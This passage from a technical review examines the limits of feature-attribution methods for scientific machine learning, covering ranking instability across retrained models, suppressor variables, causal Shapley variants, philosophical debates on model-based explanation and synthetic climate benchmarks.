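An analyst who can run the network can simply change x and see how the prediction changes. For x² − x, the prediction rises from 0 at x = 1 to 0.11 at x = 1.1, so one extra evaluation is enough to determine the direction. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task exactly and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

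A rough calculation gives the number of evaluations needed. If the network behaves unexpectedly in a share p of the neighbourhood, the probability that n random evaluations all miss this part is (1 − p)^n. With p = 5% and n = 100, that is about 0.6%, regardless of the number of features. If p is only 0.01%, reducing the probability of a miss to 1% takes about 46,000 evaluations. The evaluations can also land on combinations of features that never occur, as can happen with shuffling.

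A bigger difficulty for scientists is that direct evaluation needs a question, and many people who use these methods do not start with one. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. On a small sample, the language model agreed with human readers 88% of the time. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, about 71% had used feature attribution and 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, but 44% did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Roughly three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful.

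Scientists want something close to "understanding patterns in data," which is a broader goal than answering a yes-or-no question about one input. They can break that goal into many such questions and answer each by evaluating the network, but the hard part is still choosing the questions and combining the answers.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

An attribution can be entirely correct for one network and still change when the network is retrained. Suppose y = x1 + x2 plus noise, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. A model that uses 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 instead of x1 + x2 has an additional squared error of 0.5·(1 − ρ). For independent features, that is 25% of the variance that x1 + x2 accounts for, which is easy to notice, but at a correlation of 0.98 it is only about 0.25%. A model that uses 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 has exactly the same error, so we can't use accuracy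 to choose between the two models, even though the first makes x1 three times as important as x2 and the second does the opposite.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, base a theorem on it. (They describe the theorem of Bilodeau's group as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is wrong, since SHAP has both.) They look at global importance scores, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values, and consider rankings with these properties:

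- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of attribution scores.

Now suppose that feature j scores higher than feature k in model f, but k scores higher than j in model f′. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for f′ as well. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ puts k first, so no ranking has all three properties.

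The proof does not depend on correlation. The harder part is showing that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues do with a symmetry argument. If exchanging features j and k leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping those two inputs in any accurate model that favours j gives an exactly as accurate model that favours k.

This argument requires the features to be interchangeable, which is a much stronger condition than being correlated. In data on 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking was stable because age contributed about three times as much. In medical data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 swapped ranks in only 2% of comparisons. Correlation makes it easy for models to disagree, and rankings become unstable when the features also have similar importance. The paper's summary is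 therefore too broad in saying that no ranking can have the three properties when features are collinear (strongly correlated).

Conditional SHAP, which draws only plausible replacement values, does not help when features have equal effects, because the same swap argument applies. It is less clear how different the effects must be for a ranking to be stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, the reversal rate was 48% in one of the paper's experiments and zero in another.

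### The part that a computer has checked

Caraker and colleagues wrote their mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The formal version has 305 theorems and lemmas, and while writing it they found two contradictions in their original assumptions. The impossibility result requires only that two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, so the computer check covers it fully.

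The numerical bounds are different. They rest on some or all of 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. One of the axioms says that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the model uses it. From axioms like this the paper derives a formula for gradient boosting, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Of two features with correlation ρ, the one that happens to come first should end up with 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. Lean guarantees that the formula follows from the axioms. Whether gradient boosting obeys the axioms is an empirical matter, and at high correlations the measured ratios are far off:

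| Correlation | Formula | Trees with one split | Trees of depth 3 | Trees of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The paper describes its bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions and gives a corrected formula that fits the one-split trees better. It gives no formula for neural networks, but the theorem applies to them if the trained network relies on one feature in each correlated group more than the others and if that feature can differ between training runs.

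### How often retraining changes the order

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. All the models were XGBoost gradient-boosted trees, so the survey doesn't directly test deep networks. In 71 datasets, some pairs of features had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5. At least one of these pairs was unstable in 52 of the 77 datasets (68%), meaning that the less common order of the two features appeared in more than 10% of the models.

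The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more, but the larger datasets also have many more pairs that could be unstable. When the group repeated the analysis on eight datasets with three different settings for the trees, between 50% and 75% of them had an unstable pair.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss a borderline case. It gives the chance of detecting such a case as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. According to its table, 32% applies to a pair with a true rate of 10%, and 60% to a pair with a true rate of 15%. The table also shows that a pair with a true rate of 5%, which should not count, still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with dozens of such pairs has dozens of chances for this error. The true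 share could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

The evidence on neural networks comes from one dataset of 30 measurements on 569 breast tumour samples. Many of the measurements are nearly redundant. For example, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98. Among 20 small networks that differed in their random starting weights, 380 of the 435 pairs of features (87%) were unstable by the 10% criterion. For boosted trees, 162 pairs (37%) were unstable. The order of worst perimeter and worst area changed at a rate of 40% in the networks and 48% in the trees, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

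SHAP values for a neural network are estimates, so some of the disagreement could be sampling noise. To check, the group kept one network fixed and computed its SHAP values 20 times with different background samples. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable, or 4% with larger samples, and worst perimeter and worst area always kept the same order. So most of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks.

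Another problem with the design, and one that is harder to dismiss, is that each new seed in the main experiments also changed how the data were split into training and test sets. When the test set stayed the same, the number of unstable pairs for the boosted trees fell from 162 to 102. The 87% for networks is probably too high for the same reason, and other datasets have less redundant features. Even so, networks do not look more stable than trees. If a ranking of closely related measurements comes from one trained network, part of it probably depends on the seed.

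### Averaging over many models

Since the three properties cannot hold together, Caraker and colleagues give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them and allows ties. For interchangeable features, the averages approach each other as M grows, and the honest report is a tie. For features that really differ in importance, the noise shrinks and the order settles. The number of models this takes depends on how large the difference is compared with the noise. Let Δ be the true difference between two features' average scores and σ the standard deviation of that difference from model to model. Keeping the risk of a wrong order below 5% takes about

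M = 2.71·σ²/Δ²

In simulations with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, features from the same correlated group changed order in 16% to 19% of comparisons between single models. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to between 3% and 4%. Resampling the data used to calculate a single model's SHAP values did not help, because it addresses only the noise in the estimates.

Some pairs need far more than 25 models. For worst perimeter and worst area, Δ is only about 0.15 times σ, and the formula gives 120. The group reports that the order changed 45% of the time with single models, 30% with averages of 25 and 0% with averages of 50. But it had only 50 models in total, so the 0% probably comes from comparing the full set with itself. Training 25 or 120 copies is easy for small trees but may be infeasible for a large network that takes weeks to train.

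An attribution score averaged over training seeds describes what a training procedure tends to do with a dataset, rather than how any particular network behaves. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to explain one deployed model, but it often helps a scientist, because a feature preference that disappears with another seed is not a finding about the system being studied.

However, average scores can hide whether two features are substitutes. If half of the models rely on x1 alone and half on x2 alone, the average importance of each feature is the same as if every model used both equally. In the first case the features are evidently substitutes, while in the second the models may need both. The spread of scores across models distinguishes the two cases, so it is worth reporting with the average. *The Attribution Impossibility* divides all methods into two families, faithful but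 unstable rankings of single models and stable averages with ties, but its proof does not cover methods that report probabilities or ranges. A statement such as "x1 ranks above x2 in 60% of the models" falls outside both families and may be the most informative one available.

Averaging also covers only the models that the chosen procedure produces. Without random subsampling of the data, XGBoost is deterministic, so 50 runs give identical rankings. These rankings look stable, although equally accurate models with other rankings exist. When the group trained on different 80% subsets of the breast tumour data, 45 pairs became unstable.

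Averaging also does not solve the problem that Bilodeau's group identified. If every retrained network learns something close to x² − x, each has an attribution near −0.64 at x = 1, and so does the average over a thousand of them. The sign misleads anyone who reads it as the direction of the effect, even though all the models agree on it.

### The length of a complete explanation

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. A ranking or a list of scores is short because it leaves so much out, and the theorem implies that no other kind of explanation for a model that performs well in a complex environment can be equally short and omit nothing.

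They define three of the conditions directly:

- The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest computer program that produces the outcome y from the input x. This is a standard measure called conditional Kolmogorov complexity, written C(y|x).
- Performance is the average of −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. It is zero for a model that is always certain and always right.
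- An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the model's probabilities to any desired precision.

For interpretability they substitute length, on the grounds that nobody can take in an explanation that is too long. A short explanation may still be unreadable, but for an impossibility proof it is enough to show that a short one does not exist. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term, the result is

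average of −log Q(y|x) + average length of the explanation in bits ≥ average of C(y|x)

Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate Q and use it to compress the outcome y to about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the compressed outcome together form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program. If the shortest program has a million bits and the model predicts perfectly, the explanation also needs about a million bits. At seven bits per character, that is more than 140,000 characters, or around 50 pages.

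Suzuki and Wang mainly consider systems that generate text and images, where a single output can be very complicated. Many scientific networks output one number or a yes or no. The inequality then requires almost nothing, because a very short program can always print a very short output. It becomes meaningful again if a long list of cases is treated as one input and the list of their outcomes as one output. The explanation then has to be about as long as the description of whatever regularity connects the two lists. Random noise in the outcomes does not lengthen the explanation, since noise adds about equally to the prediction error and to the complexity.

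Whether the theorem rules out a short and completely faithful explanation of a good model depends on how simple the regularity is. If a short law governs the system, such an explanation can exist. Suzuki and Wang mention the extreme case in which the output equals the input. They suspect that no short law exists for text, given how poorly computers wrote before very large models. But they also point out that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment in practice, so a scientist cannot use the theorem to determine in advance whether a particular protein or glass has a short description.

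The theorem also applies only to explanations that leave nothing out. It does not cover an account that captures 95% of a network's behaviour, and Suzuki and Wang leave partial faithfulness to later work. They advise explaining the parts of the behaviour that matter for the purpose at hand. Murphy and Bassett's series of approximations is compatible with this limit, because the early accounts can be short if they are incomplete, and only the last has to be as long as the theorem requires.

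## Arguments about moving from the model to the natural system

The limits described so far concern how accurately an explanation describes a trained network. Scientists usually want to use the network to learn about something else, such as a disease or an ecosystem, and an accurate description of the network may not be enough for that. An example with two measurements shows how an inference from the network to the natural system can fail even when the model makes no errors and the scores describe it exactly.

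### A feature that only cancels noise

An instrument records a signal mixed with background noise, and a second sensor records the noise alone:

X1 = signal + noise

X2 = noise

The task is to predict the signal. X1 − X2 always predicts it exactly, but X2 alone would do no better than a guess because it is independent of the signal. Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable because it helps the model suppress the noise in X1.

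Suppose that signal and noise are independent and follow bell curves with average 0 and variance 1. In one case the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, so X1 is 3, X2 is 2 and the prediction is 1. With zero as the baseline, the scores are:

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Ablation to zero | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | 3 | −2 |
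| SHAP with conditional averages | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Shuffling (rise in squared error over all cases) | 4 | 2 |
| Refitting (rise in squared error over all cases) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the prediction (over all cases) | 1 | 0 |

Every method except the last gives X2 a nonzero score. These scores describe the predictor accurately, since it gets worse without X2. But a scientist who used them to list the variables related to the signal would include X2, which is unrelated to the signal.

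Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general version, in which the signal is either −1 or 1 and the noise in the two features has an adjustable correlation c. If s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise in X1, the only informative feature, and X2, the suppressor, the best linear classifier gives X2 a weight of −c·s1/s2 times the weight of X1. With c = 0.8 and s1 three times s2, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as X1's, so keeping only the top-ranked features would not remove the suppressor.

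Gradients, ablation, shuffling, integrated gradients and both kinds of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever c is not zero. So do LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions near one input, and counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change in the input that would reverse the decision. The few methods that give the suppressor a score of zero measure how the prediction varies with X2 while X1 varies as it does in the data. In the table, this measure is the covariance between the prediction and X2, which is zero because the final prediction contains none of the noise.

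A method that uses only the model cannot determine whether X2 carries information about the target or cancels noise. Suppose a reservoir's change in volume is inflow (X1) minus outflow (X2), and the two flows vary independently. The best predictor is again X1 − X2, but here X2 matters as much as X1. Because the model is the same function in both cases, distinguishing them requires the data.

### Requiring an association with the target

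In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) propose the statistical association property, which requires that a method mark a feature as important only if that feature, taken alone, is statistically associated with the target. They argue that people who use attribution to make discoveries or choose interventions already assume this property holds. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects the reading for age, and age receives a high attribution score. A researcher might then look for how ageing causes the disease.

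They make the same criticism of models that people consider interpretable. A linear model for the noise example gives the suppressor X2 a weight of −1, and additive models have the same problem. Faithfulness tests don't detect this problem, because removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives the suppressor a high score passes.

One reply is that the score correctly describes the model, which is all most attribution methods are meant to do. Haufe and colleagues accept that most of these methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but they question what "uses" means. If someone edits X2 in the data file and leaves X1 alone, the prediction changes. But a change in the noise itself shifts both sensor readings by the same amount, so the prediction stays the same. The model depends on X2 only in the first sense, and a scientist asking about nature normally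 means the second.

The reply is partly right, since it may be useful for an experimenter to know that X1 contains noise which X2 measures, and a high score for X2 is a hint of that. But the experimenter cannot tell from the score whether X2 is a suppressor or a cause.

The requirement also has a cost. If the target is the XOR of two coin flips, a method that meets the requirement must give both features a score of zero, because neither is associated with the target alone. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, concede this point, using the product of two features as their example. (They print it with the values 0 and 1, for which each feature alone is informative, but with −1 and 1 the product is XOR in another notation.)

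An association also does not show that a feature is a cause. A symptom is associated with the disease that produces it, but treating the symptom may not change the disease. Haufe and colleagues therefore present their property as necessary but not sufficient.

### Using causal knowledge to separate the cases

Martin and Haufe look for a score that ignores suppressors but still detects interactions. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The measured glucose is

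glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Breakfast and diabetes are independent. But suppose the reading is 130. If the patient's carbohydrate intake was 40, the probability of diabetes is about 87%, and if it was 80, the probability is about 1%, because the breakfast already accounts for the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates lowering the probability of diabetes. Someone who took this literally would recommend a large breakfast.

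Glucose is what causal theorists call a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Among patients with the same glucose reading, the two causes become associated even if they are independent in the population. Ordinary Shapley values include this association because they measure what a feature Xj adds once the analyst has observed the features in a set S:

E(Y | Xj, S) − E(Y | S)

Here E is the average of the target Y given what follows the bar. The new score replaces observation of S with intervention:

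E(Y | Xj, do(S)) − E(Y | do(S))

The expression do(S) means setting the features in S to chosen values, which cuts them off from their usual causes. The method then averages these differences over all sets S, with the same weights as ordinary Shapley values.

If a technician sets the glucose level by hand, the level no longer gives any information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes remain independent, so the score of carbohydrates is zero. When the score of glucose is calculated, carbohydrates belong to S. Nothing in the example causes the breakfast, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and knowing the breakfast makes the glucose reading more informative. The resulting improvement in the prediction therefore counts towards the score of glucose.

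Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley always gives a feature a score of zero if the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, implies that the feature is independent of the target. In the product example, both features have arrows to the target, so cc-Shapley can give them credit even though neither alone is associated with the target. In effect, a feature needs a direct or indirect causal connection to the target, rather than an association with it, to receive credit, which allows the method to handle both suppressors and interactions.

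The method requires the analyst to know the causal graph. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the measured ones, and that each feature means the same thing in every case, which excludes pixels. Because it needs new models for every set S, it can handle only a small number of features. Algorithms can sometimes recover the graph from data. Martin and Haufe used one in a test on 3,000 simulated systems, but these were linear with non-Gaussian noise, conditions under which recovery is known to be possible.

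The test of cc-Shapley on real data is hard to judge. In measurements of eight proteins, ordinary Shapley values gave the protein PKC a mixed or negative relation to the target protein, while cc-Shapley kept the slightly positive relation that PKC shows on its own. Martin and Haufe count this as an improvement because the graph contains colliders between the two proteins. But they also argue that single-feature relations can be incomplete, so agreement with one doesn't prove the new score correct.

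The formulas for cc-Shapley use the target Y rather than any particular network's prediction, so the score describes the natural system to the extent that the causal graph is right. But a scientist who can draw that graph already knows much of what the network was supposed to reveal.

### When predictions and explanation are both perfect

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better scores cannot on their own turn an explanation of a model into an explanation of the natural system. Scientists check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. But they want to understand the system's structure, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organization. Neither check compares how the model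 works with how the system works, so passing both does not establish that the explanation describes the system.

The first example is a group of networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Attribution maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which used different markers. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so in this case further testing exposed the problem.

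Testing on more data sometimes cannot show whether a network relies on a disease or on something correlated with it. Suppose that sick patients lie differently on the imaging table from healthy ones in every population that anyone can test. A network that uses the patient's position and a network that uses signs of the disease then make identical predictions on all available data. Adding data from another hospital doesn't help if the same difference exists there. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish the two networks, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Somebody has to create the case, for instance by altering an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. This requires knowledge about the disease and the clinic that neither the network nor its explanation can provide.

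Finally, they consider a model that agrees with the system on every input. Even then, the same behaviour can come from different internal steps. One model might calculate x1·x2 directly and another might calculate

((x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)²) / 4

which always gives the same number. A faithful account of the internal steps reports a multiplication in one model and a difference of squares in the other, and at least one of these is not what happens in nature. Comparing predictions with outcomes cannot show which. A scientist who happens to have the matching model will believe something true, but her evidence is no better than that of a colleague who has the other model and believes something false. Oh and Jin conclude that she is lucky and does not know it.

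This argument is convincing for claims about mechanism. For claims about how the outcome responds to the inputs, its strength depends on what "every input" includes. X1 − X2 equals the signal in every naturally occurring case, but reading its weights as causal effects is misleading because nothing in nature changes X2 alone. If the model and the system also agree in experiments that set each input separately, the model correctly predicts what would happen if any input changed, so a faithful account of its responses also describes the system's responses. Since Oh and Jin count counterfactual relations as structure, their conclusion seems too strong for that case. They could correctly reply that such experiments are outside evidence, but running them is also an ordinary way to test predictions.

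A modeller could instead build causal knowledge into the network, so that it can only represent systems of the right form. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a network can describe the real system, but only because the modeller built that structure in. The network can still work differently from nature at finer levels of detail than the modeller fixed.

### How possibly and how actually

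Oh and Jin do not dismiss explanations of scientific models altogether. They rely on a distinction between how something could come about and how it actually does. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* illustrates this distinction with a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of counters occupy a board. A counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. This repeats until no more counters need to move, and the board ends up segregated.

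The model explains how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences, without any discriminating institution. Whether real cities became segregated this way depends on how people actually choose where to live. Researchers tested this explanation only many years later and found limited support for it.

In these terms, Oh and Jin hold that a reliable model and a faithful explanation are never enough to establish a how-actually claim. They also set conditions on how-possibly claims. Because a feature that a network relies on may be an artefact of the data, they consider it a hypothesis worth taking seriously only if it fits earlier theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested.

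### The case for post-hoc explanation

Defenders of these methods reject the idea that a model must be transparent, or resemble its subject in detail, before anyone can learn from it. Sullivan argues that the obstacle to understanding is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. To support this she compares three deep networks that are about equally opaque:

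- A network that recognizes melanoma from photographs of skin has a strong link, because dermatologists already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. It can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- A network called Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. Its link is weaker. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, which suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.
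- A network that guessed sexual orientation from dating photographs chose correctly between two men 91% of the time when it had five pictures of each. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, and other evidence speaks against the theory.

The amount people can learn differs greatly between the three, and opacity cannot explain the difference if all three are equally opaque. This is a good argument against the view that a black box can never help people understand anything. It does not show that opacity is harmless, because someone has to find out that a network relies on grooming or on test orders, and Sullivan herself says that a general idea of what the model responds to is necessary. She considers maps of the important image regions good enough to provide that idea,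 so post-hoc explanation is useful here. Her later article *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* adds that higher stakes call for both stronger outside validation and more transparency.

Oh (2024) argues more directly in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, written before the paper with Jin, that an approximate explanation of a network can be useful if its users know where it stops being accurate, just as scientists routinely learn from models they know to be false in some respects, such as a gas of point particles. Oh also argues that understanding comes from a cycle in which the explanation suggests a hypothesis, specialists interpret it, and researchers test it against data, and not from the explanation alone.

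In a study of type 2 diabetes, networks examined stained sections of human pancreas. Most research on the disease concentrates on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The attribution maps also highlighted fat cells, so the researchers measured the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. After correcting for age, sex and body mass, they found that the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

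This is how a post-hoc explanation should be used, and researchers have confirmed other discoveries outside the model too. It is also a how-possibly result in Oh and Jin's sense. The distance has now been measured in tissue, but the idea that fat cells impair the islets is still a hypothesis. Oh admits that the defence rests mainly on this one study and offers no way to measure when an explanation is accurate enough.

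In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán argues that a scientist may believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The scientist doesn't have to see inside it, just as a biologist can trust a microscope without tracing every ray of light. Evidence of reliability comes from technical tests, the scientific knowledge and expertise surrounding the algorithm, and debate among researchers.

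On this view, high accuracy alone does not justify believing a network's outputs. Durán discusses a network that sorted photographs into criminals and non-criminals and scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He denies that its outputs justify any belief about who is a criminal, since no accepted theory of crime supports judging people by their faces. An earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023), contrasts this network with a system that proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Durán argues that the proposal deserved belief because it fitted what biologists knew about how the virus enters cells and survived a debate about possible harms.

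### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both agree that a model and its explanation cannot establish a mechanism without outside evidence. Oh and Jin accept Durán's account for predictions and object only to extending it to claims about structure. Durán also insists on fitting outputs into wider knowledge, which partly addresses their objection.

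They still disagree about what the outside evidence accomplishes. Sullivan holds that it connects the model to the world, and that the model itself then explains the phenomenon. Oh and Jin say that it turns a description of the model into a candidate hypothesis, and they leave open whether any amount of it could justify a how-actually claim. A laboratory would do the same experiment on either view, but the two sides would describe the result differently. If the experiment showed that nearby fat cells damage islets, Sullivan could say that the network now helps to explain diabetes, while a critic would say that the experiment explains it and the network only suggested where to look.

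It is also unclear whether anyone can judge a model's reliability without understanding the model. Durán thinks this is possible. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, disagrees, because infinitely many models fit any finite set of data and make different predictions about new cases. Choosing between them requires assumptions, which nobody can assess if the model is too complex to interpret. Scorzato makes an exception for searches whose results someone can check independently, such as those for new drugs or materials, because the network only has to save time if the check is reliable.

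The disagreement matters most in fields where experiments are impossible or unethical. Sullivan's list of evidence that could strengthen the link for Deep Patient includes clinical trials, further statistical models and long-term observation of patients. Oh and Jin's example of patients on the X-ray table suggests that the last two may not be enough. If the misleading feature accompanies the disease in every population, more observation makes the wrong model look better supported without distinguishing it from the right one.

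## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

In the natural sciences, nobody can look up the correct explanation to check an explanation method's scores. Researchers can instead choose a formula, generate data from it, train a network until it predicts well, and compare the explanations with the formula. If a method does badly even though the network predicts almost perfectly, scientists have reason to distrust the method on data where the answer is unknown.

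*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes a correct explanation of how the data arose from a correct explanation of what the trained model does. The formula that generated the data gives the first directly, but it gives the second only if the network has learned the formula. This condition causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

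### Synthetic sea temperatures

One benchmark for the earth sciences imitates the task of predicting a region's climate from sea temperatures. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of monthly temperature anomalies, which are departures from the seasonal average. Each map has 458 ocean cells. The maps are random, but the correlations between cells come from real observations, so neighbouring cells tend to be warm or cold together. The outcome is a sum with one term per cell:

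y = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + … + C458(x458)

Each C is a line with five bends that passes through zero when the cell has its average temperature. The slopes are random, but similar in neighbouring cells.

Because the sum has no interactions, cell i contributes exactly Ci(xi) relative to an average map. Ablation to zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give this number when applied to the formula itself, so the correct attribution does not depend on the choice among them. But the benchmark leaves out interactions, where these methods disagree most. Mamalakis and his co-authors concede that a sum may not represent more complex physical problems.

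A network with six hidden layers, trained on 900,000 of the maps, accounted for just over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear model. For each test map, the group then calculated the correlation between a method's scores and the true contributions.

Plain gradients had an average correlation of almost zero. If a cell's response simply rises with temperature, for instance, its gradient is positive in warm and cold months alike, but its contribution is positive only when the water is warmer than average. Multiplying the gradient by the input corrects the sign, and this raised the average correlation to about 0.8. Integrated gradients and ablation to zero did equally well.

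The group also tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the prediction and passes it back through the network, dividing the amount at each unit among the units that feed into it. The basic rule again scored about 0.8. A popular variant, which counts only positive contributions within the network, gave every cell the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it showed the whole Atlantic raising an outcome that the Atlantic had lowered.

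A correlation of 0.8 means that the scores account for only about 64% of the variation in the true map. Ablation to zero would give a correlation of exactly 1 if applied to the formula itself, so its shortfall must come from the network. The network predicts the outcome almost perfectly but depends on the individual cells differently than the formula does. Because neighbouring cells are correlated, this difference reduces accuracy only slightly, as in the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.98.

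The conditions were also unusually favourable. Mamalakis's group generated a million maps so that the network could approximate the formula very closely, whereas a century of monthly observations provides only 1,200. When the group applied gradient × input to the linear model, which had learned the formula much less well, the explanations had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the correct ones.

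### Circles, squares and a shifted zero

The group next tested a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022), each image has 65 × 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames. The network must identify which shape covers more pixels. After training on 450,000 images, it correctly classified slightly more than 99% of 50,000 new images. Relative to a blank image, pixels in circular frames should count towards the answer "circles" and pixels in square frames against it.

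The table gives the correlations with the truth in both benchmarks. The first column contains averages over all test maps, and the second contains approximate values for the example images the group discusses.

| Method | Sea temperatures | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Ablation to zero | 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for networks | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
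| LRP, basic rule | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | lower | 0.1–0.2 |
| LRP, the two rules combined | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 |

The combined rule did best on the frames. It uses the positive-only rule in the layers that detect patterns and the basic rule in the later layers, which gives smooth maps with mostly correct signs. Several of the other maps were noisier, since noise in the gradients can carry over to methods that use them.

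However, the right explanation is less certain here than for sea temperatures, because a network could judge the size of a frame from its edges and corners without weighing every pixel equally. A faithful map of such a network would be patchy and score badly, while a method that smoothed over the patches would score well. Such smoothing may partly explain the combined rule's high score.

A second experiment with the frames is easier to interpret. Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, which changed the frames from 1 to 0 and the background from 0 to −1. They then adjusted the network's first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. Converting kelvin to degrees Celsius shifts data in a similar way. Gradient × input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and most versions of LRP now gave the frames a score of zero, because these methods multiply by the input value,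 and highlighted the frames' outlines instead. Deep SHAP, which takes its reference from the training data, gave much the same map as before. Integrated gradients would also have given much the same map if its baseline had been moved to −1 along with the background.

### One prediction, four baselines

The baseline can change an explanation even when the method and units stay the same. *Carefully Choose the Baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2023) demonstrated this with 80 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100. The network received one simulation's temperature map for a year, with 10,512 cells, and predicted that year's global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations. It had to separate the warming common to all the simulations from the natural fluctuations in the one it was given. Its average error on simulations held back from training was about 0.07°C.

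For one simulated map of the year 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. The group explained this prediction with integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, using four baselines.

| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the most credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
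| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
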